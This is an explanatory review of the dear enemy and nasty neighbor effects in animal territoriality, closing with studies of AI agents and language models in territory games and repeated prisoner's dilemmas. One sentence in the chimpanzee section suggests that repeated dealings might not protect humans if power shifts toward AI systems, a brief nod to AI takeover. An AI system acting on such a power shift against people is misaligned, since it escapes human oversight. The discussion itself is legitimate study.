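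*Complex Games*, Florida State University's summary of Mesterton-Gibbons's research, describes a solution with three thresholds for animals that differ in strength. An owner should help a neighbor only if the owner is stronger than some minimum and the neighbor is weaker than some maximum. A floater should challenge an owner only if the floater is stronger than a separate minimum. Helping a weak neighbor makes sense because that neighbor is more likely to lose without help, and its replacement will probably be stronger.

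The model allows an owner to help a stronger neighbor under some ecological conditions, which include the cost of fighting. Suppose strength runs from 0 to 1. If helpers must be above 0.7 and the neighbors they help below 0.4, every helper is stronger than the neighbor it helps. But if helpers need only be above 0.4 and neighbors below 0.7, an owner of strength 0.5 should help a neighbor of strength 0.6. Fiddler crab helpers have always been larger than the neighbors they helped, which fits the first case. A species whose owners help stronger neighbors would be better evidence for the model, because simpler reasoning wouldn't have predicted it.

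### Fiddler crabs that fight for their neighbors

Backwell and Jennions (2004), in *Animal behaviour*, reported what they considered the first compelling evidence that owners help neighbors strategically. They studied *Uca mjoebergi*, a fiddler crab that lives on mudflats near Darwin, Australia. An average male's territory is about 10 centimeters across, and floaters wander the mudflats trying to evict owners. According to *Fiddler crabs help weaker neighbors* (Hopkin, 2004), a larger neighbor helped fight the intruder in about 6 percent of the fights the researchers documented.

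The researchers also replaced some crabs' neighbors with strangers. Established neighbors usually settle disputes by shoving, but the new pairs locked claws and tried to twist each other off their feet. This is direct evidence that a resident loses more to a new neighbor than to an old one (*N* is above zero). A resident may lose even more to a large newcomer, because bigger crabs hold bigger territories and may try to take more ground.

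Many of those fights probably gave the neighbor no reason to help, which may be why the figure is only six percent. In a later experiment in Mozambique on another species, *Uca annulipes*, males helped only neighbors smaller than themselves, and only when the intruder was larger than the neighbor but smaller than the helper, as Milius reported in *Science News*. These limits make sense because a neighbor can probably beat a smaller intruder alone, and an intruder larger than the helper might beat them both.

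The size rule also makes reciprocity an unlikely explanation, since the small crab will not help the large one in return. The large crab still benefits because it keeps a weak neighbor. Males in Mozambique also defend female neighbors, but researchers think these males receive matings in return, according to HeraldNet's *Fiddler crabs trade sex for survival, study finds*. If so, defending a female could benefit the male even if replacing a neighbor did him no harm.

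Kinship cannot explain all of the help either, because some crabs defend neighbors of another species. In *Interspecific assistance*, Booksmythe, Jennions and Backwell simulated intrusions on the smaller neighbors of large *Uca elegans* males. The large males helped in half of the trials when the intruder was an intermediate-sized *U. elegans*, whether the neighbor was *U. elegans* or *U. mjoebergi*. They helped in only 15 percent when the intruder was *U. mjoebergi*, possibly because a male of another species doesn't compete for the same females and so makes a less troublesome neighbor.

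It is less clear that crabs help because they know their neighbors. In *The effects of neighbor familiarity and size on cooperative defense*, Booksmythe, Hayes and colleagues (2012) replaced large males' small neighbors with crabs that were smaller than the originals, larger, or the same size, then simulated an intrusion. Males were as likely to help an unfamiliar neighbor of the original size as a familiar one, but less likely to help a replacement of a different size. The researchers conclude that these crabs don't recognize neighbors individually, but use size as a cue to identity.

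This result fits the theory only loosely. A crab that could judge what each neighbor was worth should not have become less willing to help when its new neighbor was smaller, since a smaller crab needs more help and poses less of a threat. The crabs may instead follow a rough rule, such as helping any neighbor of about the usual size. That rule would work well enough in nature, where a sudden change in a neighbor's size almost certainly means a new neighbor. Owners that cannot recognize a neighbor would also seem to have little reason to fight replacements so fiercely, unless the newcomers differed in size or started the fights.

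Joint defense occurs in other animals, though biologists have documented few cases. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review that mainly covers primates, describes rock pipits that pause their own disputes when an intruder arrives and drive it out together. In the cichlid *Astatotilapia burtoni*, Weitekamp and Hofmann (2017) found that whether a territorial male helps defend his neighbor's territory depends on how threatening the intruder seems.

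Great tits, unlike the crabs, do seem to help familiar neighbors more. In an experiment described in Live Science's *Birds Form Alliances With Long-Term Neighbors*, a researcher approached nests as a mock predator. Longtime neighbors helped drive her away in 14 of 16 trials, compared with only 2 of 16 for unfamiliar neighbors. But a predator near one nest also endangers the nest next door, so birds could gain from mobbing it even if a replacement neighbor would cause no trouble. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar pairs may mean that birds take this risk only beside neighbors they expect to return the help.

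### A stake in the nest next door

A male also benefits when the neighboring territory does well if some of the chicks there are his. *Extra-Pair Mating and Evolution of Cooperative Neighbourhoods*, a 2014 study by Eliassen and Jørgensen, models the consequences. In the simplest version of the model, two pairs nest side by side. Each male divides a fixed amount of effort between defending his territory and caring for the chicks in his nest. The share of food he controls depends on how hard he defends compared with his neighbor and with floaters. Chicks need both food and care to survive.

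Both pairs would raise more chicks if the males stopped competing with each other and spent the time on care. But if each male fathers only the chicks in his own nest, this truce is unstable, because a male that keeps fighting gets more of the food. Now let *x* be the share of chicks that each male fathers in the other's nest. His total becomes

(1 − x) × chicks raised at home + x × chicks raised next door

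If a male took food from his neighbor and so raised one more chick while the neighbor raised one fewer, he would gain (1 − *x*) − *x*, or 1 − 2*x*, chicks of his own, where *x* is the share of chicks sired by extra-pair males. With no extra-pair paternity he gains a whole chick, and when *x* is one half he gains nothing. At the skylarks' rate of about 20 percent, he would still gain at least 0.6 of a chick. The gain would be larger if his extra-pair young were spread over several nests, because fewer of them would be in that neighbor's nest. By itself, extra-pair paternity at this level would weaken but not remove a male's reasons to fight his neighbor.

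The model also explains why females might mate with neighbors. Doing so gives the neighbor a reason to compete less for food, so the female's own mate can defend less and care more for her chicks. In the two-nest version, extra-pair paternity rises until each male fathers half of each brood. A similar effect takes more extra-pair paternity in neighborhoods with more pairs, because several neighbors can take advantage when one male relaxes his defense.

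In a separate version about predators, males that may have young in several nests spend less effort on their own brood and more on watching for predators and driving them away. Females still benefit overall, because the added protection is worth more than the care they lose.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that females control how much they mate outside the pair and that males know how their offspring are distributed across the nests. Real males may guard their mates, and they would have good reason to, since in the model a male loses heavily when his own partner becomes more promiscuous. Eliassen and Jørgensen accept that mate guarding could keep extra-pair paternity below the level they predict.

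They point out that neighbors sired 95 percent of the extra-pair young in one song sparrow population and 88 percent in another. This fits their model, but it fits the threat hypothesis equally well, since it also means that neighbors are the main danger to a male's paternity. Red-winged blackbirds provide more specific support. In some populations, a male may let females he has mated with outside the pair feed on his territory, and may defend their nests against predators, but not do the same for other females. But this shows only that males favor those females. A more relevant test would be whether a male is gentler toward a neighbor whose nest contains his chicks than toward one whose nest does not.

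Comparing species with different lifespans is another way to test the model. When animals can expect to breed again, males that lose paternity do better to save their effort for a later season. Females then gain less from extra-pair mating, and in the model both extra-pair mating and tolerance between males decline. Retaliation should work better in long-lived species, because neighbors are more likely to meet again. If the dear enemy effect is stronger in long-lived species, shared paternity is probably not the main reason for it.

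### Company outside the breeding season

Many birds defend territories only while they breed, then join flocks for the rest of the year. Each spring they must settle their boundaries again, and this is often when they fight most. New Holland honeyeaters, for example, attack other birds much more often early in the breeding season than in the middle. Ramellini and colleagues suggested in 2025 that birds could reduce this fighting by spending the off-season with their former neighbors.

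Flocking together in winter might help the birds because they stay familiar with one another, or because together they can keep outsiders away from land they will want in spring. Flocking also helps birds survive the winter. If the flock consists of former neighbors, each bird benefits when the others survive, since it will have fewer new boundaries to settle. Biologists call this kind of benefit *interdependence*.

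Several parts of this proposal are plausible. Hooded warblers still recognize their neighbors' songs after a winter away. Great tits that spend the winter together are more likely to nest next to each other in spring. Neighboring groups of superb fairywrens often join up in winter, and the birds then perform risky predator-distracting displays mainly to help companions they know well.

None of this shows that spending the winter together makes spring boundaries easier to settle, and Ramellini and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Great tits may meet in winter and nest close together in spring because they like the same part of the wood. Golden-crowned sparrows keep the same winter companions from year to year but breed far apart, so they must get something else from the company. Flocking also protects birds from predators, whoever their companions are. To support the hypothesis, a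 study would have to show that birds prefer former neighbors in winter and then fight those neighbors less in spring.

Even that might only show that some pairs get along better than others all year. An experiment that changed which birds spent the winter together, for instance by controlling access to feeders, could rule this out.

### Do familiar neighbors improve survival and breeding?

If stable neighbors are valuable, territory owners that have them should save energy, live longer or raise more young. Disputes can slow weight gain in southern pied babblers, which live in groups in the Kalahari Desert. Humphries, Nelson‐Flower and colleagues (2021), in *Kinship, dear enemies, and costly combat*, trained wild babblers to step onto a scale for a mealworm. They weighed 30 birds on two mornings less than a week apart, one with a territorial conflict of at least five minutes and one without.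 The birds gained 0.43 grams an hour on mornings with a conflict and 1.21 grams an hour on mornings without one.

Over a typical morning's observation of about 2.2 hours, the difference comes to 1.7 grams, or about 2 percent of a babbler's weight. The feeding time lost during the conflict itself seems too short to explain all of it. Even a 15-minute conflict would take up only 11 percent of the morning, yet the birds gained weight 64 percent more slowly. They may also have spent time traveling to the boundary or watching for the other group afterward. Or food may have been scarcer on mornings with conflicts, which could have both slowed the birds' weight gain and sent them to the edge of their territory.

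Conflicts between unrelated groups were shorter when their territories overlapped more. Humphries and colleagues take overlap as a sign of familiarity and count this as a dear enemy effect, but they acknowledge that less aggressive groups may both tolerate more overlap and end conflicts sooner. Conflicts between related groups were short regardless of overlap, averaging 391 seconds compared with 471 between unrelated groups. Neither overlap nor kinship predicted how often groups had conflicts or whether these escalated to chasing or fighting, which happened in about one in eight. Any benefit of familiarity therefore comes from shorter conflicts, but nobody weighed the birds after short and long conflicts to test whether the birds benefit.

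*Familiar neighbors enhance breeding success in birds* (Beletsky and Orians, 1989) reports a 10-year study of red-winged blackbirds in which males with familiar neighbors fledged more young each year than other males. Ramellini and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of females nesting on each male's territory. Females may prefer a quiet neighborhood, but they may also prefer good marsh, which males have more reason to return to. Males with familiar neighbors are also more experienced on average, because a male new to the area can't have familiar neighbors at the start of the season. A fairer test would compare returning males with and without returning neighbors.

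Grabowska-Zhang, Wilkin and Sheldon (2012) used 41 years of records on great tits in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, to count how many of each bird's neighbors had shared a boundary with it the year before. The number ranged from 0 to 11. *Birds benefit from knowing their neighbors* (2011), a news report on this research, describes a large effect on breeding success but adds that Grabowska-Zhang could not explain it. Males with familiar neighbors may not have had to renegotiate their boundaries. But birds with many familiar neighbors must also live where many birds survive from one year to the next, and such places may be good for raising chicks regardless of whether the neighbors are familiar.

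Red squirrels in the Yukon live alone, and each defends a store of food. University of Exeter's *Squirrels need good neighbours*, a news release about 22 years of data, reports that a four-year-old squirrel had a 68 percent chance of surviving another year and a five-year-old had a 59 percent chance. For five-year-olds that had kept all their neighbors, the chance was 74 percent. Among squirrels with more familiar neighbors, males also sired more pups, and females had more pups that survived their first winter. Living near relatives did not improve survival, though few neighbors were closely related.

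The researchers saw no sign that familiar squirrels helped each other directly, and they suggest that long-term neighbors may spend less energy on defense. That is plausible, but a gap of this size could also arise if the squirrels had no effect on one another at all. Suppose half of them live in good patches, where each has an 80 percent chance of surviving any year, and half in poor patches, where the chance is 50 percent. Each squirrel has two neighbors, and nobody knows which patches are good. Among squirrels that survive a year, those whose neighbors both survive are mostly in good patches, and those whose neighbors both die are mostly in poor ones:

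| Neighbors after one year | Share of surviving squirrels in good patches | Average chance of surviving the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Both still alive | 80% | 74% |
| Both dead | 20% | 56% |

With these invented numbers, squirrels with stable neighbors live longer only because they live in better places. The real Yukon squirrels may well also benefit from having stable neighbors. Comparing squirrels in the same patch over several years, with similar food and numbers of predators, would remove much of the effect of location.

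An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could catch randomly chosen neighbors, move half of them elsewhere so that newcomers took their places, and put the other half back as a control. If owners beside newcomers then survived less often or raised fewer young, the change of neighbor would be the likely cause. In a similar experiment, Backwell and Jennions gave crabs new neighbors, but they showed only that fighting was harder, not that the crabs died sooner or had fewer young.

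## When neighbors are the greater threat

A stable neighbor is worth keeping only if it takes less than its replacement would. Where neighbors take more than strangers do, the threat hypothesis predicts a nasty neighbor effect, but the familiarity hypothesis doesn't. Such cases can help separate the two explanations if someone has measured what neighbors take.

### Striped mice and lost paternity

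Striped mice live in arid parts of South Africa in groups of up to 30 adults. Each group has one breeding male, up to four breeding females, and grown offspring that stay at home. In *The nasty neighbour in the striped mouse (Rhabdomys pumilio) steals paternity*, Schradin, Schneider and Lindholm (2010) tested 14 breeding males in a neutral arena, a box about a meter long. Each male met a breeding male from an adjoining territory in one trial and one from further away in another, about six days apart on average. A board separated the two mice for five minutes while they ate sunflower seeds, provided to calm them. The researchers then removed the board and watched for up to 15 minutes.

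The males made an average of 5.0 aggressive acts a minute toward neighbors and 1.1 toward strangers (p = 0.001). The size of that difference is unreliable because the researchers stopped a trial as soon as the mice began biting. They stopped nine of the 14 trials with neighbors and six of those with strangers. A mouse that chases its opponent three times and bites within 20 seconds scores at least nine acts a minute, so a few very short trials could have raised the average a lot. The direction of the difference is much more certain, because T = 0 means that no male was more aggressive toward the stranger.

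Schradin and colleagues then predicted that neighbors would also be the main rivals for paternity, and tested the DNA of pups from nine groups. Of the 101 pups whose paternity they could classify, the group's own breeding male had sired 64.4 percent, neighboring males 27.7 percent and unknown males 6.9 percent. A son living at home had sired the remaining pup. This is a strong test because the researchers measured the danger separately from the aggression, so the paternity results could easily have failed to match the behavior. The results also provide a measured value for one of the probabilities in the expected-loss formula.

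The count for neighboring males includes six pups sired by roamers, solitary males without territories whose large ranges overlap those of several groups. Roamers are closer to floaters, although the mice may know them well. If they were counted as strangers, neighbors would have sired 22 pups and strangers 13. But strangers far outnumber neighbors, so an individual neighbor would still be a much greater danger than an individual stranger.

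Some of the lost paternity probably didn't matter much to the breeding male. He sired about 80 percent of the pups of older females, but only about 12 percent of the pups of young females born in the group that season. Many of those young females were his daughters, and he may even benefit if they mate with someone else. The difference between neighbors and strangers was largest among the older females' pups, where he had most to lose. Neighbors sired an average of 1.8 of these pups per group, and unknown males sired 0.1.

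The study doesn't link the two measurements for individual males, so it can't show whether males that lost more pups to neighbors were also more aggressive toward them. The males may also have been retaliating for earlier intrusions. Comparing aggression toward neighbors and strangers outside the breeding season, when there is no paternity to lose, would help. The researchers report that breeding males made only 0.2 aggressive acts a minute outside the breeding season, but they compare neighbors with strangers only within it.

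Schradin and colleagues expect the nasty neighbor effect to be more common in species where neighbors sire more of the young. But paternity doesn't seem to be the only factor, since song sparrows show the dear enemy effect for most of the spring even though neighbors sire most of the extra-pair young.

### Theft and takeovers

Neighbors can also be the greater threat when there are no matings to lose. Temeles found in 1990 that northern harriers, a kind of hawk, responded more aggressively to neighbors than to floaters on their feeding territories. A floater might want the whole territory, but a neighbor lives close enough to hunt there whenever the owner is busy elsewhere. Even if the neighbor takes little food each time, it can come back every day.

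Banded mongooses, small carnivores that live in groups, have more to lose to neighbors than to strangers. Live Science's *Scientists find mongooses are nasty to neighbors, friendly to strangers* describes Müller and Manser's study of more than 200 of them in Queen Elizabeth National Park, Uganda. The researchers placed urine and feces from neighboring groups, strangers and the residents themselves in the center and along the edges of seven territories. More than twice as many mongooses gave worry calls at neighbors' scent as at strangers'. They also sniffed more of the neighbors' samples, but the calls are better evidence of alarm, because other members of the group hurried over and joined in.

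Neighboring groups sometimes invade, drive out residents of their own sex and take over, which a lone mongoose, for example, can't do. Strangers are often less dangerous because social animals tend to leave home alone or in small parties, as *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* points out.

These mongooses have plenty of chances to learn about their neighbors. *The dynamics of social cohesion in response to simulated intergroup conflict* reports an average of 0.8 encounters with rival groups a week, or about 40 a year, rising to 2.9 a week when a group's females are in estrus. If repeated meetings were enough to produce restraint, banded mongooses should show it. The higher rate during estrus suggests that the groups are competing for mates as well as land.

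Newey, Robson and Crozier reported in 2010 that weaver ants, which nest in trees, are also more aggressive toward neighboring colonies than distant ones. A worker from the next tree may be followed by many others, and its colony competes for the same branches and prey, whereas one from a distant colony is probably lost and can do little harm alone.

Familiarity may still matter in such species because it can help animals judge which neighbors to fear. *Dwarf mongooses pre-emptively alter their behaviour relative to the threat posed*, a 2026 study, found that the mongooses adjust their behavior to the threat from particular rival groups even when no rivals are present. Scent marks can give them only a rough idea of a group's size, since about 60 percent of its adults mark at any one site. The mongooses may also remember earlier encounters, and those memories should stay accurate for days or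 weeks because group sizes and ranges are fairly stable. If so, familiarity improves an animal's estimate of the danger and leads to restraint only when the neighbor turns out to be fairly harmless.

### Crowding and scarcity

Crowding should make neighbors more of a threat, because an animal has more of them and each may have less food and space of its own. Female mound-building mice tend to be more aggressive toward their immediate neighbors, particularly when pregnant. *Female Chemical Signalling Underlying Reproduction in Mammals* attributes increased competition between neighbors in late summer to a higher density of females and less nutritious food. Since the two changes happen together, it is hard to say how much crowding would matter if food stayed plentiful.

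Crowding could also make owners more aggressive toward everyone. Yoon and colleagues concluded in 2012 that breeding density predicted differences in territorial aggression between populations of orange-crowned warblers. But if aggression toward neighbors and strangers rises by the same amount, D doesn't change. Among the late-season skylarks, crowding may have removed the dear enemy effect, but it didn't reverse it.

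People also sometimes compete harder with those closer to them. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024), in *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, gave 12,863 people in 51 countries ten units of money, each worth one minute of the average local wage. Attackers could spend units to try to take an anonymous opponent's money, and defenders could spend units to protect theirs. An attacker who spent more than the defender took what the defender had left. Either way, both lost what they had spent. People spent about a third of a unit more attacking someone from their own country than attacking foreigners or people whose nationality they didn't know. They also spent slightly more defending against compatriots.

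In a British sample, the effect was larger among people who thought they competed more with compatriots for scarce resources, which fits the threat hypothesis. But a compatriot isn't a neighbor in the sense used for animals. The participants didn't know their opponents and got no feedback between decisions, so neither familiarity nor retaliation could have restrained them. In another British sample, participants entrusted more money to compatriots than to foreigners, but also spent more on attacking compatriots.

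### Queenless ants and the spread of cheaters

In the ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*, neighbors may be dangerous because they can bring cheaters into the colony. Colonies have no queen, and the small workers reproduce as well as work. Some colonies also contain cheaters, which are larger ants that reproduce but don't work. Cheaters leave more offspring than workers do, so their share of an isolated colony grows until too few workers remain to keep it going. Both workers and cheaters migrate between colonies, and residents attack immigrants, especially those from nearby colonies.

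Das Bairagya and Chakraborty (2026), in *Hostility prevents the tragedy of the commons in metapopulation with asymmetric migration*, modeled how this hostility could help. Workers and cheaters in their model play a prisoner's dilemma. Among workers, a worker earns 1 and a cheater earns 1.5. Among cheaters, a cheater earns 0 and a worker earns −0.01, because it works for a colony that produces no young. Let *h* be the chance that residents kill an immigrant, and let *m* be the rate at which each kind of ant migrates per generation. Because cheaters migrate more, hostility puts them at a disadvantage of

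h × (m for cheaters − m for workers)

In the version with two colonies, workers can keep cheaters out entirely if this disadvantage exceeds the cheater's advantage among workers, which is 0.5. If the disadvantage is less than 0.01, colonies that already consist almost entirely of cheaters die out. If both kinds of ant migrate at the same rate, the disadvantage is zero, and both colonies die out no matter how hostile their residents are.

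The real migration rates are about 0.01 for cheaters and 0.00001 for workers. Even if residents killed every immigrant (*h* = 1), cheaters' disadvantage would be only about 0.00999, far too small to keep them out. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty find that colonies can still survive at realistic migration rates, with cheaters more common in one colony than in the other, but survival may then depend on how many workers the colonies start with.

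To study the nasty neighbor effect, they arranged five colonies in a ring and assumed that 90 percent of immigrants come from adjacent colonies. The first two rows of the table show the patterns they compared.

| Pattern of hostility | Chance of killing a nearby immigrant | Chance of killing a distant immigrant | Average over all immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dear enemy | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.525 |
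| Nasty neighbor | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Equally hostile to both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.750 |

Colonies with the nasty neighbor pattern survived at lower rates of cheater migration. Das Bairagya and Chakraborty correctly attribute this to higher average hostility, but that difference limits what the comparison can show. Residents with the nasty neighbor pattern kill more immigrants, and killing 75 percent of all immigrants would raise the average further. Fighting has no downside in the model, so ants have no reason to go easier on strangers. If ants could fight only a limited number of times, concentrating on nearby colonies would make sense, because most cheaters come from there.

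The model also fixes the level of hostility instead of letting it evolve. It shows that a network of hostile colonies can outlast a tolerant one, but not that an unusually hostile colony would do better than its neighbors.

### Chimpanzee raids on neighboring groups

Müller told Live Science in 2007 that he expected other species that fight fiercely with neighboring groups, including chimpanzees, to show results like those from banded mongooses. Between 1998 and 2008, members of the Ngogo chimpanzee community in Kibale National Park, Uganda, killed 21 chimpanzees from neighboring groups, 13 of them from an area to the northeast. In 2009 the community moved into that area, adding 6.4 square kilometers, or 22 percent, to its territory.

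*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compared births and infant deaths before and after this expansion.

| | Three years before | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant died before age three | 41% | 8% |

At the rates after the expansion, a female that lived to 50 could expect to raise 7.4 young to the age of three, compared with 2.2 at the rates before it. Wood and colleagues think this is because the females ate better and fewer hostile neighbors were left to kill their infants. Better fruit crops don't seem to explain the difference, because the share of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion.

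This is a single community with no comparison group, so something else may have changed at about the same time. The estimates are also imprecise. The risk of infant death was 5.7 times higher before the expansion, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 21.5. Still, the attackers may risk so little that killing neighbors would be worthwhile even if the effect were much smaller.

The killings don't by themselves show a nasty neighbor effect. Chimpanzees presumably meet their neighbors much more often than groups from further away, so they would kill more neighbors even if they were equally hostile to both. But they do show that chimpanzees can gain more by killing a familiar neighbor than by tolerating him. A songbird that drives out its neighbor usually gets a new one. Male chimpanzees normally stay in the group they were born in, so no floater arrives to replace a male that dies. His group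 becomes weaker, and the attackers may be able to take its land.

### The split at Ngogo

After the expansion, the Ngogo community grew to nearly 200 chimpanzees, the largest group ever recorded, and then split in two. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the split from 30 years of observations. The community had long contained two loose clusters, the Western and the Central. According to *When Former Friends Become Enemies*, a summary of the study, about 29 percent of the chimpanzees changed clusters from one year to the next. Forty-four percent of the infants born between 2004 and 2014 had parents from different clusters.

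On June 24, 2015, a party of Western chimpanzees heard Central chimpanzees nearby, fell silent, and then ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them. Sandel said in Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a ‘civil war’* that nobody had seen this at Ngogo before. The clusters avoided each other for six weeks and gradually drew apart. By 2017 they used largely separate areas, and the middle of their old territory had become a border. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports that by 2018 they were two groups, with 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group.

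Between 2018 and 2024, the Western group attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants. Another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness, and the Western group may have killed some of them too. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) puts the death rate from the attacks at about 3.4 percent of the Central group a year, more than 30 times the median for chimpanzees elsewhere.

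The victims and attackers had lived, fed, groomed and patrolled together for years. A 2013 photograph shows two adult males, Morton and Garrison, sitting side by side. They were friends before the split left Morton in the Central group and Garrison in the Western one. Members of the Western group killed Morton in 2024, according to *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026), a radio station's report from November. The report doesn't mention whether Garrison took part. Sandel's team has recorded at least two more attacks on Central males since the study's data ended, and in April one of the researchers said the conflict was continuing.

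A chimpanzee community at Gombe, Tanzania, also split in the 1970s. Over four years, males from one side killed all six males and an adult female on the other, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. Some primatologists doubted that the Gombe split was natural, because researchers had been feeding the chimpanzees bananas, but nobody fed the chimpanzees at Ngogo.

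### When one side can attack at low risk

The Western group succeeded even though it was smaller than the Central group. Chimpanzees spend the day in small parties that keep changing, so a patrol can catch a rival with few companions nearby. Larson (2026), in *Why chimp friends turned into foes in an unprecedented 'civil war'*, describes how a patrol of about 13 Western adults arrived at dusk in 2019 and found a male called Basie, whom they had known all their lives. Three surrounded him, and when he jumped from his tree, ten attacked him on the ground. He died the next day.

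Numbers like these make a fight less risky for each attacker. Suppose a cornered male injures one attacker in half of all attacks. A lone attacker has a 50 percent chance of injury, while each of ten attackers has a 5 percent chance. The real risk is probably even lower, because ten chimpanzees can hold a victim down.

Knowing which animal is stronger can prevent a long fight when the stronger one only wants the other to leave. But if the stronger animal gains by killing its rival, the same knowledge makes an attack more attractive. Long acquaintance may also help attackers judge when a rival is vulnerable.

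Retaliation also works less well when attacks kill. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, neither neighbor can change the chance of another round, but an attacker that kills its rival reduces that chance to zero. The victim's group can still retaliate, but each death leaves it with fewer males to fight. For the same reason, a high chance of future dealings may not protect the weaker side if power shifts between humans and AI systems. The Central group still had more members than the Western group when they separated, and it isn't clear why it made none of the 24 recorded attacks. Sandel told Mongabay that a key question is how the Central group will fight back.

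The two groups had also stopped having young together. The last infant known to have parents from both groups was conceived in March 2015, so by the time the killings began, a Western male that killed a young Central infant was unlikely to be its father.

Social ties may still have had an effect while they lasted. The chimpanzees still knew their old companions when the first killings happened, but they had stopped spending time together about three years earlier. Five older males with strong ties throughout the community died in 2014, along with a female, probably of a respiratory illness. A new alpha male took over the following year, and a second outbreak of illness killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017. Sandel and colleagues think changes in relationships were enough to divide the community and lead to violence.

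That may be right, but competition could still be the underlying cause. Michael Wilson, a primatologist who wasn't involved in the study, suggested to Mongabay that competition for territory or food might have changed the relationships. Sandel suspects that food wasn't short, but the team is still investigating. With only two recorded splits, it is hard to separate the effects of lost friendships from those of group size, disease and competition between males.

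Living next to a rival group doesn't always lead to killing. Bonobos are close relatives of chimpanzees and, like them, live in groups of many males and females, where females usually leave the group they were born in. Yet bonobos often spend long periods with members of other groups, and severe aggression between groups is rarer than in chimpanzees, though *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* reports that it can occasionally turn deadly.

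## Repeated dealings among AI systems

Researchers can set what an AI agent remembers and what it stands to lose, whereas biologists can only estimate these for an animal. In principle, AI researchers could therefore separate the explanations for the dear enemy effect more cleanly than any playback experiment, but few have tried. Most of the relevant experiments measure how often agents cooperate, and only a handful vary whether the partner is familiar.

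### Territory games in Melting Pot

In 2021, the AI company DeepMind released Melting Pot, a collection of simulated games for testing how AI agents behave in groups. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes two games about territory.

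In both, nine agents move around a map for 1,000 time steps and earn rewards by claiming sections of wall. A claimed section becomes active after 100 steps and then has a 1 percent chance of producing a reward at each step, so a section claimed at the start and held to the end produces about nine rewards. Agents can claim wall by touching it or by firing a beam that reaches two sections deep. If a double wall separates two agents, one of them can claim the side that faces its neighbor, which Leibo and colleagues consider somewhat aggressive. Agents can also fire a more destructive beam. Two hits from it permanently destroy a section of wall, and one hit removes an agent for the rest of the game and frees everything it had claimed.

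In *Territory: Rooms*, each agent starts in its own room, which suggests an obvious way to divide the map. The agents can't talk, so any agreement to respect the rooms has to be tacit. An agent that breaks into a neighboring room may gain a lot of wall, but it destroys some of that wall on the way in and leaves its own room undefended, giving others a reason to invade.

DeepMind trained groups of agents together and then tested them with agents they had never met. The unfamiliar agents in this game were aggressive, because they had trained alongside others that earned rewards for destruction. These are the results for a standard learning method called A3C:

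| Situation in *Territory: Rooms* | Average reward per tested agent |
|---|---|
| All nine agents trained together | 236.3 |
| Eight agents that trained together, joined by one unfamiliar aggressor | 186.4 |
| One agent among eight unfamiliar aggressors | 27.3 |
| One agent among eight aggressors, after training against them | 273.4 |
| Nine agents acting at random | 10.4 |

The agent that had trained against the aggressors earned ten times as much as the one that hadn't, and more than agents earned in a group that had trained together. Leibo and colleagues point out that the aggressors often fight one another, so a visitor can do well by moving in after a battle. Familiarity helped the agent here, but probably by teaching it when to invade.

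The unfamiliar agents were also more aggressive than the familiar ones, so this isn't a neighbor-stranger test. The scores also measure how much the agents earned, not whom they attacked. In the other game, *Territory: Open*, the unfamiliar agents claimed as much wall as they could but rarely attacked. A lone A3C agent earned 60.4 among them and 77.3 among its training partners. The drop was 22 percent, compared with 88 percent in *Rooms*, which gives some idea of how much aggression matters, although the maps also differ.

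Agents that trained together didn't always get along, either. In *Rooms*, agents trained with another learning method, V-MPO, earned only 54.4 each when playing among themselves, but 128.0 when an aggressor replaced one of them.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) added unfamiliar agents that do nothing and others that claim a moderate area and mostly tolerate their neighbors. It also added a game called *Territory: Inside Out*, in which five agents work their way into a maze that changes every game, so they have to settle new borders each time.

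An idle neighbor can upset a peaceful group, because the agent that takes over its land may end up with more than it can defend, which tempts others to invade. Agapiou and colleagues also report that some trained agents earned less than an agent acting at random when they were alone among idle agents in *Rooms* or tolerant ones in *Inside Out*. Those agents either didn't notice that their new neighbors were harmless or didn't take advantage of it.

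The agents in Melting Pot stop learning before the tests begin, which may be part of the problem. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that can adapt by using a record of their past play. The agents had to cook with an unfamiliar partner whose way of playing never changed. They often did worse than agents acting at random, and they didn't improve with more time together. Explanations of the dear enemy effect based on familiarity assume that animals learn from their encounters, but these agents mostly didn't learn from theirs.

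### How language models respond to a defection

Language models seem to adapt faster. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) had them play against 240 well-known strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player either *cooperates* (holds back) or *defects* (intrudes) in each round. When an opponent changed strategy partway through, the models responded within a few rounds.

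In an early study, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and other models play repeated games against one another. After its partner defected once, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game, even if the partner went back to cooperating. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which three other models of the time, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, played 100 rounds against opponents that defected at different rates. All three were at least as cooperative as a typical person.

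In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as tit for tat, and varied the chance that a game would end after each round. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished those that defected. OpenAI's models cooperated often, which hurt their scores badly among hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after an opponent had exploited it.

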